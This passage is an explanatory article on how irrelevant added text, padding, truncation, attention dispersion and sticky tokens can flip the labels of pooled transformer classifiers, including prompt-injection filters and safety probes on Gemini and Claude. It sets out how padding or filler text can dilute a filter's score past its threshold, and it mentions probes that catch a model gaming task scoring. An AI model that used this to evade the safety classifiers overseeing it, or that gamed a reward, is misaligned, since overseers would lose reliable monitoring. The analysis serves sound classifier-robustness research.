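# How irrelevant added text changes the output of transformer classifiers that use pooled representations

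## What a pooled text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. In everyday software, the label is often the answer to a yes-or-no question. Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a handbook on fast classifiers, gives the examples of whether an email is spam and whether a chatbot's reply is safe to display. A pooled text classifier condenses the whole input, whether four words or several pages, into a single fixed-length list of numbers, and a short formula turns that list into a yes or a no. This is fast and takes little compute, but irrelevant text goes into the same list as relevant text and can shift the numbers enough to change the answer.

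### From message to label

Suppose a shop wants to pick out the complaints in its incoming mail, and a customer writes "My parcel never arrived".

A tokeniser first cuts the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers still use as a reference point, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI-written text, BERT receives at most 512 tokens of each document, and the software drops the rest.

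BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a token vector, and revises it in each layer. The base version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "arrived" after "never" differs from the vector for "arrived" after "finally". Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, note that from the second layer onwards each vector can carry information about all the others, and therefore about word order.

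In a bidirectional model such as BERT, each token's vector can depend on every other token in the text. In a causal model, such as the GPT and Llama models, which write text one token at a time, it can depend only on the token itself and earlier tokens. A postscript at the end of the customer's message could therefore change the vector for "never" in BERT, but not in Llama.

The classifier now has four token vectors and must combine them into one, called the pooled vector. Pooling is the rule for combining them. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example gives each token two invented numbers instead of 768: "My" (0.2, 0.6), "parcel" (0.8, 0.4), "never" (1.8, 0.2) and "arrived" (1.2, 0.8). If the rule is averaging, the pooled vector is (1.0, 0.5).

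A small classifier, the head, turns this vector into a number, the decision score. The simplest head is linear:

score = w·z + b

Here z is the pooled vector, w is a list of weights, one for each number in z, and b is a constant called the bias. The dot means multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the products. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. With w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the customer's message has a score of 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. The label is positive ("complaint") when the score exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0, the message is labelled a complaint with a margin (the distance between score and threshold) of 1.0.

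Many systems then pass the score through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that it looks like a probability. A score of 1.0 becomes 0.73, and the threshold of 0 becomes 0.5. Because the sigmoid always increases, a threshold of τ on its output gives the same labels as a threshold of ln(τ/(1 − τ)) on the raw score. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Beyond Red-Teaming* to prove results about toxicity classifiers from the linear part of the head alone.

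Now suppose the customer's mail program attaches a long legal footer, and the pooled vector moves to (0.4, 0.9). The score becomes 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.6, so the label turns negative even though the parcel is still missing. This is a label flip, a change in the yes-or-no output when only irrelevant text has changed.

### Common pooling rules

Averaging is only one way to get from many vectors to one. The rules in common use are these:

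- Mean pooling averages all the token vectors.
- First-token pooling keeps only the vector of a special classification token that BERT-style tokenisers place in front of the text.
- Last-token pooling keeps only the vector of the final token, the one token in a causal model that can draw on the whole input.
- Maximum pooling keeps the highest value that occurs anywhere in the text, usually the highest score of any single token.
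- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the classifier computes from the token vectors themselves.

Some rules are hybrids, such as the maximum of a rolling average over neighbouring tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) test this rule alongside the simpler ones in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Some of the rules differ less than they appear to. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* that mean pooling and first-token pooling both produce approximately a weighted average of the parts of the text, since the first token collects its content from the others through attention.

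### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of positive inputs that it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of negative inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Kezins and colleagues examine their toxicity classifiers at one threshold that balances the two errors and another just low enough to catch every toxic text in their evaluation set. In a hypothetical set of 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts, a classifier might miss 10 toxic texts and wrongly flag 5 harmless ones. If a lower threshold catches all the toxic texts but flags 40 harmless ones, the false negative rate falls from 10% to zero and the false positive rate rises from 5% to 40%.

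Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on what the classifier is used for. *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation* (2026) notes that in content moderation, a false negative lets harmful content through, while a false positive suppresses harmless speech, with speech in minority dialects especially at risk. Developers weigh the two errors differently. Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model stricter than those for earlier models, and accepted that they would block more harmless requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

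A single accuracy figure can hide a difference in error rates between classes. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, built a classifier that sorts Arabic prompts into safe and unsafe. It was right on 96% of their development data, in which four-fifths of the prompts were unsafe. It missed 3% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged 12% of the safe ones, and its performance fell markedly on a test set in which half the prompts were safe. Studies of added text therefore need to count flips from positive to negative separately from flips from negative to positive.

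### Three designs

Pooled classifiers differ in where the token vectors come from and in which parts of the system training can change.

An encoder is a transformer, usually bidirectional, that outputs vectors rather than text. To build a fine-tuned encoder with a head, the developer takes an encoder already trained on a large body of general text, attaches a head, and trains both together on labelled examples, so that the token vectors also adapt to the task. *Detecting the Machine* does this with BERT and a head on the classification token. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) does the same with ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to sort opinions into five classes.

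This design is common in prompt screening, where a filter checks what goes into a chatbot or an AI agent. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptGuard 2, a filter that Meta uses in production. It is a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and scans user prompts and the web pages and tool outputs that an agent reads. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless English prompts, the larger version of PromptGuard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks. Its predecessor caught 21.2% at the same false-positive rate, although the two were almost equal on a measure that averages over all thresholds. The open-source toolkit LLM Guard also screens prompts with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses as an external baseline.

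A causal language model can replace the encoder. McKenzie and colleagues replace the model's final layer, which predicts the next token, with a linear head and fine-tune the whole model. *From Generative Modeling to Clinical Classification* (2026) uses a GPT model to classify hospital notes. It applies the head to the last non-padding token, because GPT has no classification token, and trains only the head and the network's final block.

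A classifier can be built by training only a head on top of a frozen embedding model, which is a transformer designed to turn a text into a single vector. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a study of a French encoder, trains the full system to find the best performance it can reach, and trains the head alone to judge how good the encoder's vectors already are. Training only the head is practical because one vector can serve many heads. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) fits eight linear classifiers to the same 3,072-number vectors from OpenAI, one for each psychological risk factor in a chatbot's replies. AlDahoul and Zaki's best safe-or-unsafe classifier on development data used the same OpenAI model. A hosted service of this kind returns only the finished vector, so its customers cannot change the pooling rule.

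A general-purpose vector may lack information the task needs. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), a study of groups of chess-playing AI agents, put a linear head on a frozen encoder and compared it with a word-counting method. On familiar data, the encoder scored 0.814 and the word-counting method scored 0.993, because the words that best distinguished the classes were lost when the encoder compressed the text to 384 numbers.

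An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a larger language model that is already running for another purpose, such as answering the user. Kramár and colleagues take the token vectors from one layer near the middle of Gemini and train a probe to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a smaller Claude model adds about 25% to the running cost, while a simple probe adds almost nothing because it reuses existing vectors. The smaller Claude model is a guard model, a language model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe.

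A probe can pool before or after it applies its weights. Cunningham and colleagues pool the token vectors and then apply the head, while Kramár and colleagues apply the weights to each token and then pool the scores. The order matters with maximum pooling, but with a linear head and mean pooling the results are identical. In the parcel example, the four tokens score −0.2, 1.2, 3.4 and 1.6 before the bias. Their average is 1.5, and adding the bias of −0.5 gives 1.0 again.

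Probes have moved quickly from research into products. Google DeepMind has put them into the public versions of Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse in real time. Probes often work as a first stage that passes doubtful cases to a language model, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both companies use this arrangement. The second stage is useful because a language model can catch more. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built to spot high-stakes conversations caught 43% of them, while the best language model caught 55%. Probes can also do more than screen prompts. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing the task.

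### Added text, and what ought to happen

The original text is the part of the input that should decide the label. Added text is the rest of the input, whether it comes before, after or inside the original text. In the parcel example, the customer's sentence is the original text and the legal footer is added text.

Most added text is ordinary material, such as signatures, quoted emails, pasted documents and blocks of code, that people include without thinking about the classifier. Researchers also insert filler, such as placeholder text or passages on unrelated subjects, so that they can vary its amount and position while keeping the original text the same. Other people add text to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. Results for one of these sources may not apply to the others. Unlike filler, a quoted email is often about the same subject as the message above it. Someone trying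 to evade a classifier can keep whatever text works, so tests with random filler will tend to understate the risk of evasion.

The expectation under test is that adding irrelevant text to an input should not change its label. The score may change, as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold.

Added text is sometimes relevant because it can change what a message means. If the customer had written "Please translate this for my homework: My parcel never arrived", the shop would have no complaint to deal with, and the classifier would be right to change its label. Relevance is harder to judge in real filters. In Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity classifiers, breaking into a system is legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with what authorisation, which the surrounding text may show. McKenzie and colleagues find that whether a conversation is high-stakes often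 depends on the whole conversation. A fair test therefore needs added text that doesn't change the correct label, and the surest way to check this is to have people label the combined input.

The wording of the question also matters. Adding harmless text around a complaint doesn't change the answer to "Does this input contain a complaint?", but it can change the answer to "Is this input mainly a complaint?" A classifier trained on labels for the second question would be correct to change its answer as the harmless text grew.

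## What added text changes before pooling

Added text can affect the label through changes that happen before pooling. It can change how the tokeniser splits the original text, push part of that text past the length limit, and alter the token vectors of whatever remains.

### Tokenisation at the join

Many tokenisers treat the space before a word as part of the word's token. A word at the start of a text has no space before it, so its tokens can differ from those of the same word later in the text. A Stack Overflow question, andrea's *bart tokenizer tokenises same word differently*, gives an example from BART. BART's tokeniser cuts "Thames is a river" into five tokens because it splits "Thames" into "Th" and "ames". When "We are in London." comes first, "Thames" is one token and the sentence about the river has four.

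Even a word that stays whole can become a different token. In Hugging Face's documentation for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a similar tokeniser, "Hello" is token 31414 at the start of a text and token 20920 after a space. The model looks up a different starting vector for each token. An optional setting removes the difference by putting a space before the first word, but the documentation warns that this may reduce performance because the model's training texts had no such space.

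If nothing separates the two texts, a single token can also span the join. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes this problem where a user's prompt meets a model's continuation. *SuperBPE* also gives a partial remedy, pre-tokenisation, which first splits the text into chunks such as words and punctuation marks. No token can cross from one chunk into the next (*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, 2025), so a space or line break between the original and added text usually limits the change to the word at the join. That word is a negligible part of a long email but a quarter of a four-word message.

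### Truncation

BERT and RoBERTa accept up to 512 tokens, including two special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the input. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.tokenization_roberta* subtracts these two from the limit, which leaves 510 for text.

Suppose a 100-token message follows a 450-token prefix. The prefix fills 450 of the 510 places, so only the first 60 tokens of the message fit, and the software drops the last 40. If the customer's complaint is in those 40 tokens, nothing about it reaches the head. In general, with a limit of L tokens and a prefix of p tokens, at most L − 2 − p tokens of the original text remain, and none remain once p reaches L − 2.

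This assumes that the software cuts from the end, which is the usual default. A 450-token suffix would then lose 40 of its own tokens, and the whole message would fit. Text inserted in the middle would push out whatever comes last. If the software cuts from the beginning instead, the suffix would push out part of the message, and a prefix of the same length would not.

No pooling rule or threshold can make up for truncation, because the missing tokens have no vectors to pool. Researchers can also mistake the effect of truncation for an effect of attention or pooling. With a 100-token message, any prefix longer than 410 tokens causes truncation, so a drop in accuracy beyond that point may be due entirely to the lost text. To study attention or pooling, an experimenter has to keep the combined input within the limit or record how much of the original text was lost. Newer encoders with higher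 limits have the same problem with longer inputs.

### Padding

Classifiers usually process texts in batches. The texts differ in length, but the hardware works on rectangular tables of numbers. Hugging Face's *Padding and truncation* explains that the software therefore adds special padding tokens to the shorter texts, usually until they are as long as the longest text in the batch.

Padding carries no meaning and should have no effect on the label. To keep it out, the tokeniser produces an attention mask, a list with a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token. The classifier needs this mask twice. Inside the transformer, the mask stops real tokens from drawing on padding. The transformer still outputs a vector at every position, including the padded ones, so the pooling step needs the mask as well. With hᵢ for the token vector at position i and mᵢ for its mask value, the correct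 mean is:

z = Σ mᵢhᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Leaving out the mask can make a message's label depend on which other messages are in its batch. In the parcel example, the four real token vectors have a mean of (1.0, 0.5), and the decision score is 1.0. If the message shares a batch with a ten-token message, it gets six padding tokens. Suppose the transformer outputs (0, 0.5) for each of them. The mean over all ten positions is then (0.4, 0.5), the score falls to 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the classifier no longer reports a complaint.

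Programmers sometimes leave out the mask, both when averaging and inside the transformer. In the forum thread *Bert output for padding tokens*, a BERT user works out that an averaging layer without a mask includes the padding vectors. VanRoy (2022), in *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?*, reports that if the programmer supplies no attention mask, the library's BERT code creates one filled with 1s, so the real tokens attend to the padding.

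Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, deliberately made this second mistake by putting up to 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of each prompt in ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They then compared the internal vectors with those for the plain prompt. The vectors changed most in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, and stayed fairly stable in the Gemma models. The quality of the generated text fell sharply in both Llama 2 models and one of the small Qwen models from four padding tokens onwards. Asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model answered normally with four padding tokens, gave an empty answer with eight, and produced disconnected fragments with 16.

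The same experiment measured how clearly the vectors of harmful prompts separated from those of harmless ones. In most models the separation shrank only a little, with no clear relation to the amount of padding. Vectors can therefore move a long way while the two classes stay apart. A head that is already trained can still misclassify them, because its weights and threshold stay fixed.

### Self-attention and the position of added text

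With truncation and padding under control, added text still acts on the original text through attention. In each layer, the transformer multiplies every token vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score of token i for token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key:

eᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ

The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

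αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ/θ) / Σₗ exp(eᵢₗ/θ)

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Lowering the temperature θ concentrates the weights on the tokens with the highest scores. The layer adds yᵢ to the vector that token i already had (a residual connection), then processes each token's vector separately in a small feed-forward network. Each layer contains several such attention mechanisms in parallel, called attention heads, which are unrelated to the classifier's head.

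Masking uses the same formula but replaces a padding token's score with a very large negative number, whose exponential is practically zero. *MaBERT* (2026), an encoder design for long inputs, also does this in its attention pooling.

Softmax gives some weight to every token in its denominator, so an extra token always lowers the weights of the existing ones if their scores stay the same, even when its own score is very low. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) cite a proof of this by Barbero and co-authors in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. Which original tokens lose weight depends on the type of model and on where the added text goes.

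A causal model sets eᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, so later tokens get a weight of exactly zero. If a legal footer follows the message "My parcel never arrived", the first-layer vector for "never" still depends only on "My", "parcel" and "never", so the footer doesn't change it. The same is true of the other three message tokens, so the second layer gets the same inputs for all four and produces the same outputs. This holds through every layer, so the footer leaves the four vectors unchanged, apart from rounding. A disclaimer before the message can change all four, because each message token can attend to it in every layer.

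In a bidirectional model, every token attends to the footer from the first layer onwards, wherever the footer is placed. An added prefix also shifts the original tokens to later positions. BERT adds a learned vector for each position, so the shift changes the original tokens' vectors before they enter the first layer.

| Where the added text goes | Original token vectors that can change in a causal model | In a bidirectional model |
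|---|---|---|
| Before the original text | All | All |
| Inside the original text | Those after the insertion | All |
| After the original text | None | All |

The table shows which vectors can change, but the size of the change has to be measured. The "None" in the last row also requires that joining the texts leaves the last original token intact. It applies only to the original token vectors, because a suffix can still change the pooled vector by adding its own token vectors. If an activation probe scores each token of a causal model separately, the original tokens get the same scores whatever follows them, so a suffix can affect the result only through how the probe combines the scores.

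### Why attention weights spread out

Suppose one token has an attention score of 3, all other tokens have a score of 0, and θ is 1. The high-scoring token gets 87% of the weight when there are four tokens in total, 17% when there are 100, and 2% when there are 1,000, although the scores stay the same.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this spreading, which they call dispersion, is unavoidable under certain conditions. Let all scores lie between a minimum m and a maximum M, and call the difference δ. The top of the softmax fraction is at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the sum below it is at least exp(m/θ). Hence no weight can exceed

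exp(δ/θ) / n

As n grows with δ and θ fixed, every weight tends to zero. Each weight is also at least exp(−δ/θ)/n, so even the least relevant tokens keep a weight of order 1/n.

This result requires bounded scores, and a second proof shows that transformers have them. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, continuous layers built from feed-forward networks and softmax attention, a fixed temperature above zero, and an attention head that can attend to the whole input. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of starting vectors. Continuous layers keep these vectors bounded, and attention only takes weighted averages, so the scores stay within fixed limits however long the input is. The result covers both BERT-style and GPT-style models, because the last token of a causal model can attend to everything before it.

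The theorem guarantees dispersion at some length, but possibly one far longer than real inputs. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across attention heads and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. With the average δ and a temperature of 1, the bound limits any one token to about 7% of the weight in a 4,000-token input and 58% in a 512-token input. For the head with the largest δ, the bound sets no limit until the input exceeds 2.6 million tokens. So an encoder with BERT's length limit may have attention heads that concentrate their weight on a few tokens in every input it can accept, though the example with scores of 3 and 0 shows that other heads can lose most of that concentration within 100 tokens.

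Veličković and colleagues studied dispersion in a small network with a single attention head. Each input was a set of items, each with a random value between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The task was to name the class of the item with the highest value. They trained the network on sets of 5 to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing. The attention weights were sharp at the sizes used in training and became close to uniform on the largest sets.

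Part of that decline probably comes from the task itself getting harder. With more random values between 0 and 1, the two highest are closer together, so the network has to make finer distinctions as well as resist dispersion. Irrelevant text around a complaint is usually an easier case, because most of it looks nothing like a complaint.

One of the paper's proofs is closer to the case of a classifier reading filler. It compares an input of one decisive token and many copies of a neutral token with an input of only neutral tokens. Once the decisive token's attention weight falls below the smallest difference the computer can represent, a network with a single attention head produces the same output for both inputs and must get one of them wrong. In a deep transformer, residual connections preserve the decisive token's information in its own vector, but Veličković and colleagues argue that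 dispersed attention heads still cannot pass it to the other tokens.

### Sharper and sparser attention

Since the proof depends on softmax with a fixed temperature, one remedy is to change the temperature. Veličković and colleagues lowered it whenever the weights were too spread out, which raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. This worked in the toy network without retraining, but it failed in Gemma 2B until they also used the new temperature rule during fine-tuning.

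Another method, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies all attention scores by s · log n, where s is a constant that training can adjust. If one token leads all others by a gap of g, its weight becomes

n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

which approaches 1 for long inputs when sg is greater than 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dispersion for failures in searching very large document collections inside a model's input, and tests this method with s starting at 0.43. At that value a gap of about 2.3 is enough.

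Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find in a simplified model that a scaling factor of log n marks a critical point. With weaker scaling, all token vectors collapse towards one direction, and with stronger scaling, each token attends only to itself. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many tokens have scores close to the highest one, which is why earlier analyses reached different answers, from √(log n) to (log n)². The damage from added text therefore depends on its tokens' scores as well as its length. A thousand tokens with scores far below the highest take much less attention weight than a thousand with scores close to it.

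Sparse attention gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. The simplest version applies softmax only to the k highest scores. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that this prevents dispersion. The proof uses entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when one token has all the weight and log n when n tokens share it equally. Because only k tokens have nonzero weight, the entropy cannot exceed log k, however long the input is.

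Vasylenko and colleagues use a more flexible function called α-entmax. It computes a threshold from the scores, gives zero weight to every token below it, and shares the weight among the rest. An irrelevant token with a low enough score therefore leaves all existing weights unchanged, which softmax cannot do. Their variant, ASEntmax, also learns how to adjust the scores to the length of the input. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, then tested them on looking up stored items in sequences of about 65,000. Accuracy was 95.3% with ASEntmax, 26.7% with Scalable-Softmax, 9.3% with plain α-entmax and 3.0% with ordinary softmax.

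The other results in that study show that preventing dispersion is not enough to maintain accuracy on longer inputs. Top-k attention with k = 32 does not disperse, yet its accuracy on the same lookup task fell to 6.2% at four times the training length. Ordinary softmax scored 100% at that length and 80.2% at 256 times the training length. On a sorting task, every method scored zero at eight times the training length. Larger language models trained on 2,048-token inputs showed a similar pattern. ASEntmax found a hidden passage in 97.4% of 16,000-token inputs, against 0.8% for softmax, but scored only 25.4% on a harder version at 8,000 tokens.

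These experiments mostly test causal models on retrieval and copying, so they provide little evidence of how often a pooled classifier changes its label. They make it plausible that dispersion causes errors on inputs much longer than those in the training data. A developer with an existing softmax encoder would probably have to retrain it to benefit from sparse attention.

### Sticky tokens

Dispersion comes from many added tokens that each take a little weight, but a few unusual tokens can have a large effect on their own. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies such tokens in embedding models. It measures how alike two texts are by cosine similarity, the dot product of their vectors after scaling each to length 1.

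A token is sticky, in their definition, if repeating it in one sentence of any pair brings the similarity of the pair close to a fixed value. That value, u, is the average similarity between the vectors of all tokens in the model's vocabulary. Formally, for all sentences s₁ and s₂ and for insertion at the beginning, at the end or at random positions,

|Sim(s₁, I(s₂, t, n)) − u| ≤ ε

Here I(s₂, t, n) is the second sentence with n copies of token t, and ε is a tolerance that the researchers set for each model. Sticky tokens make most unrelated sentences look more alike, but they can make similar sentences look less alike.

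Testing every token on every pair of sentences would take too long, so the detection method narrows the search in four steps:

1. Keep only the sentence pairs with a similarity below u, where a pull towards u is easiest to see.
2. Remove vocabulary entries that the tokeniser cannot decode or could never produce from real text.
3. Insert each remaining token into five sampled pairs, score it by how much and how often it raises the similarity, and keep the top 2%.
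4. Check these candidates against the definition on all the pairs from the first step.

The researchers used eight insertions per sentence. On one model, the results matched those of a slower run with ten insertions and ten pairs in 92.1% of cases. Across 40 models, they found 868 sticky tokens, between 2 and 103 per model. The number per model had no consistent relation to the size of the model or its vocabulary. Many of the tokens were special or unused vocabulary entries, or fragments of non-English words.

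To measure the harm, Chen, Wang and colleagues inserted sticky tokens at the start or end of texts from standard benchmarks, adding one for every ten tokens of text. The largest loss they highlight is on NFCorpus, a medical document search benchmark, where the score of the model sentence-t5-base fell 52.3%, from 28.64 to 13.65. The same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced the score only to 28.48. On SciFact, a search task with scientific claims, the same model lost 41.5%, while a larger model, UAE-Large-V1, lost 1.7%.

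The largest loss that sticky tokens caused on a classification task was 22%, for GritLM-7B on a task of recognising what users want from a voice assistant. Random tokens alone lowered its score on that task by 10%. For sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens lowered the scores on three classification tasks by between 2% and 4%, and random tokens did slightly more harm on one of the three. In six of the 11 models tested, the average percentage loss was larger over the three classification tasks than over the three search tasks.

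Attention offers a partial explanation. In the intermediate layers of sentence-t5-base, sticky tokens often received more than 40% of the other tokens' attention weight, which was rare for ordinary tokens. The difference grew in the later layers and was greatest near the end. The analysis covers one model, and the researchers call it preliminary.

Ordinary signatures and footers are unlikely to repeat a sticky token often enough to have effects of this size. The study also covers only open models, partly because the vocabularies of closed ones are hard to obtain. It does not show whether hosted models, such as the OpenAI model behind AlDahoul and Zaki's prompt classifier, also have sticky tokens.

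## Mean pooling and dilution

In a causal model, appended text does not change the vectors of the original tokens, so if it flips the label, the cause must be the pooling step. With mean pooling and a linear head, a short calculation gives the amount of appended text needed to flip the label.

### The flip threshold

Under mean pooling, a linear head's decision score is the average of the token scores, as in the parcel example:

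w·(Σhᵢ/n) + b = Σ(w·hᵢ + b)/n

McKenzie and colleagues define their mean-pooled probe by averaging token scores. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same and also uses the token scores to draw heat maps of a text.

Suppose the original text has n tokens with an average score of s, and the added text has m tokens with an average score of t. Both averages include the bias, and the threshold is 0. The token scores add up to ns + mt, so the new decision score is

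S = (ns + mt)/(n + m)

The denominator is always positive, so the label depends only on the sign of ns + mt. If s is positive and t is negative, each added token takes |t| away from the original total. The label turns negative once

m/n ≥ s/|t|

If a message has 40 tokens with s = 1.2 and the added text has t = −0.4, the message contributes 48 to the total and each added token subtracts 0.4. The 120th added token brings the total to zero, and the label flips because a positive label requires a score above the threshold.

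| Added tokens | Weight of the original text | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.20 |
| 40 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 80 | 33% | 0.13 |
| 120 | 25% | 0.00 |
| 200 | 17% | −0.13 |
| 400 | 9% | −0.25 |

The first 40 added tokens remove two-thirds of the margin, and it takes another 80 to remove the rest. The reason is easier to see in another form of the same equation:

S = t + (s − t) · n/(n + m)

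The original text has weight n/(n + m) in the average, and this field calls the decline in that weight dilution. As the weight falls, the score moves from s towards t, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Because the flip depends on the ratio of the two lengths, short messages take the least added text to flip. A 400-token message takes ten times as much as a 40-token message with the same average score. "My parcel never arrived" has four tokens with an average score of 1.0. The legal footer that moved its pooled vector to (0.4, 0.9) could consist of 32 tokens with an average vector of (0.325, 0.95) and an average score of −0.8. At that average, five footer tokens are enough to flip the label.

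For a threshold τ other than zero, the condition becomes m/n ≥ (s − τ)/(τ − t). In the 40-token example, lowering the threshold to −0.2 raises the number of added tokens needed to flip the label from 120 to 280. With a threshold of −0.4 or below, the label never flips, because the score stays above t.

If t is zero or positive, no amount of added text can flip a positive label at a threshold of zero, because ns + mt is never less than ns. The score can still fall a long way. With t = 0, adding 3,960 tokens to the 40-token message reduces its score from 1.2 to 0.012. The label stays positive, but with almost no margin.

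So added text can flip the label only if it counts as evidence for the other answer, since reducing the original text's weight is not enough. Ordinary text probably does count in most classifiers. For example, a complaint detector whose negative examples were ordinary mail has learned to give ordinary mail negative scores. The same arithmetic applies in the other direction. If s is negative and t is positive, a harmless message gets a positive label once m/n exceeds |s|/t.

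The formula uses only the average score of the original text, so it doesn't account for how the scores are distributed. In the 40-token message, four tokens might score 15.6 each and the other 36 might score −0.4, which also gives an average of 1.2. Those 36 tokens dilute the signal before anyone adds a footer. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), a study of how to detect environmental, social and governance topics from a model's internal vectors, notes that mean pooling weakens signals that only a few tokens carry, because it treats every token equally. Mean pooling was not the best rule on any of that study's three tasks. To avoid this dilution, Kramár and colleagues built a probe that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens.

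When predicting a flip in practice, the equation is exact only if t is the average score of the added tokens in their actual place. Suffix tokens still draw on the text before them, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes in its account of pooled probes. A footer that follows a complaint may therefore get a different average score from the same footer on its own, and the average may drift as the footer gets longer.

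### Bidirectional models and scaled vectors

In a bidirectional model, the original tokens draw on the added text as well. Their average score changes from s to some new value s′, and the added tokens have an average of t′. The decision score is still a weighted average of the two, and its change has two parts:

S − s = [n/(n + m)] · (s′ − s) + [m/(n + m)] · (t′ − s)

Added text can change a mean-pooled representation by changing the original token vectors and by adding its own vectors to the average. A prefix in a causal model also has both effects.

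The change in the original vectors can make a flip more or less likely. With 40 added tokens, the causal example has a score of 0.4. If the added text also lowers the original average from 1.2 to 0.8, the score falls to 0.2. But the added tokens' vectors may also take in information from the complaint. If that raises their average from −0.4 to 0.2 while the original average stays at 0.8, the score is 0.5, above the causal score. Scoring the two texts separately therefore doesn't give the flip point of a bidirectional model.

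Many embedding models also scale the pooled vector to length 1. This does not change the label if the bias and the threshold are both zero, because dividing a number by a positive length cannot change its sign. With a nonzero bias, scaling can change the label. The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than they are, and scaling lengthens it again. This enlarges w·z but leaves b unchanged, so the score is no longer a weighted average of the two texts' scores.

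The guarantee about positive added text can then fail. Suppose two texts of equal length have pooled vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the head has w = (−1, −1) and b = 1.2. Each text scores 0.2 alone, but together they have a scaled vector of (0.71, 0.71) and a score of −0.21, so two positive texts combine into a negative one. This can happen only when the bias is positive. When the bias is negative, two negative texts can combine into a positive one, as reversing the signs of w and b in the example shows.

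Scaling also changes how much each text counts. A text whose token vectors point in many directions has a short average vector, so it influences the direction of the combined average less than its number of tokens would suggest. The difference can be small, as in the parcel example, where scaling moves the flip from the fifth footer token to the sixth with the same w and b.

### Varied content and the pooled vector

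Gao and colleagues analyse scaled vectors with whole sentences in place of tokens. They take k sentence vectors v₁, …, vₖ, each of length 1. The average of these vectors is μ, and the pooled vector is μ scaled to length 1. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity. C_pair is the average distance between two different sentences, which measures how varied the text is. C_mean is the average distance between a sentence and the pooled vector. Their first theorem connects the two:

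C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

The more varied the sentences, the further the pooled vector is from them on average. The proof takes two steps. First, the average similarity between the sentences and the pooled vector equals the length of μ, so C_mean = 1 − ‖μ‖. Second, expanding the squared length gives k products of a sentence with itself, each equal to 1, and k(k − 1) products of different sentences, which average 1 − C_pair:

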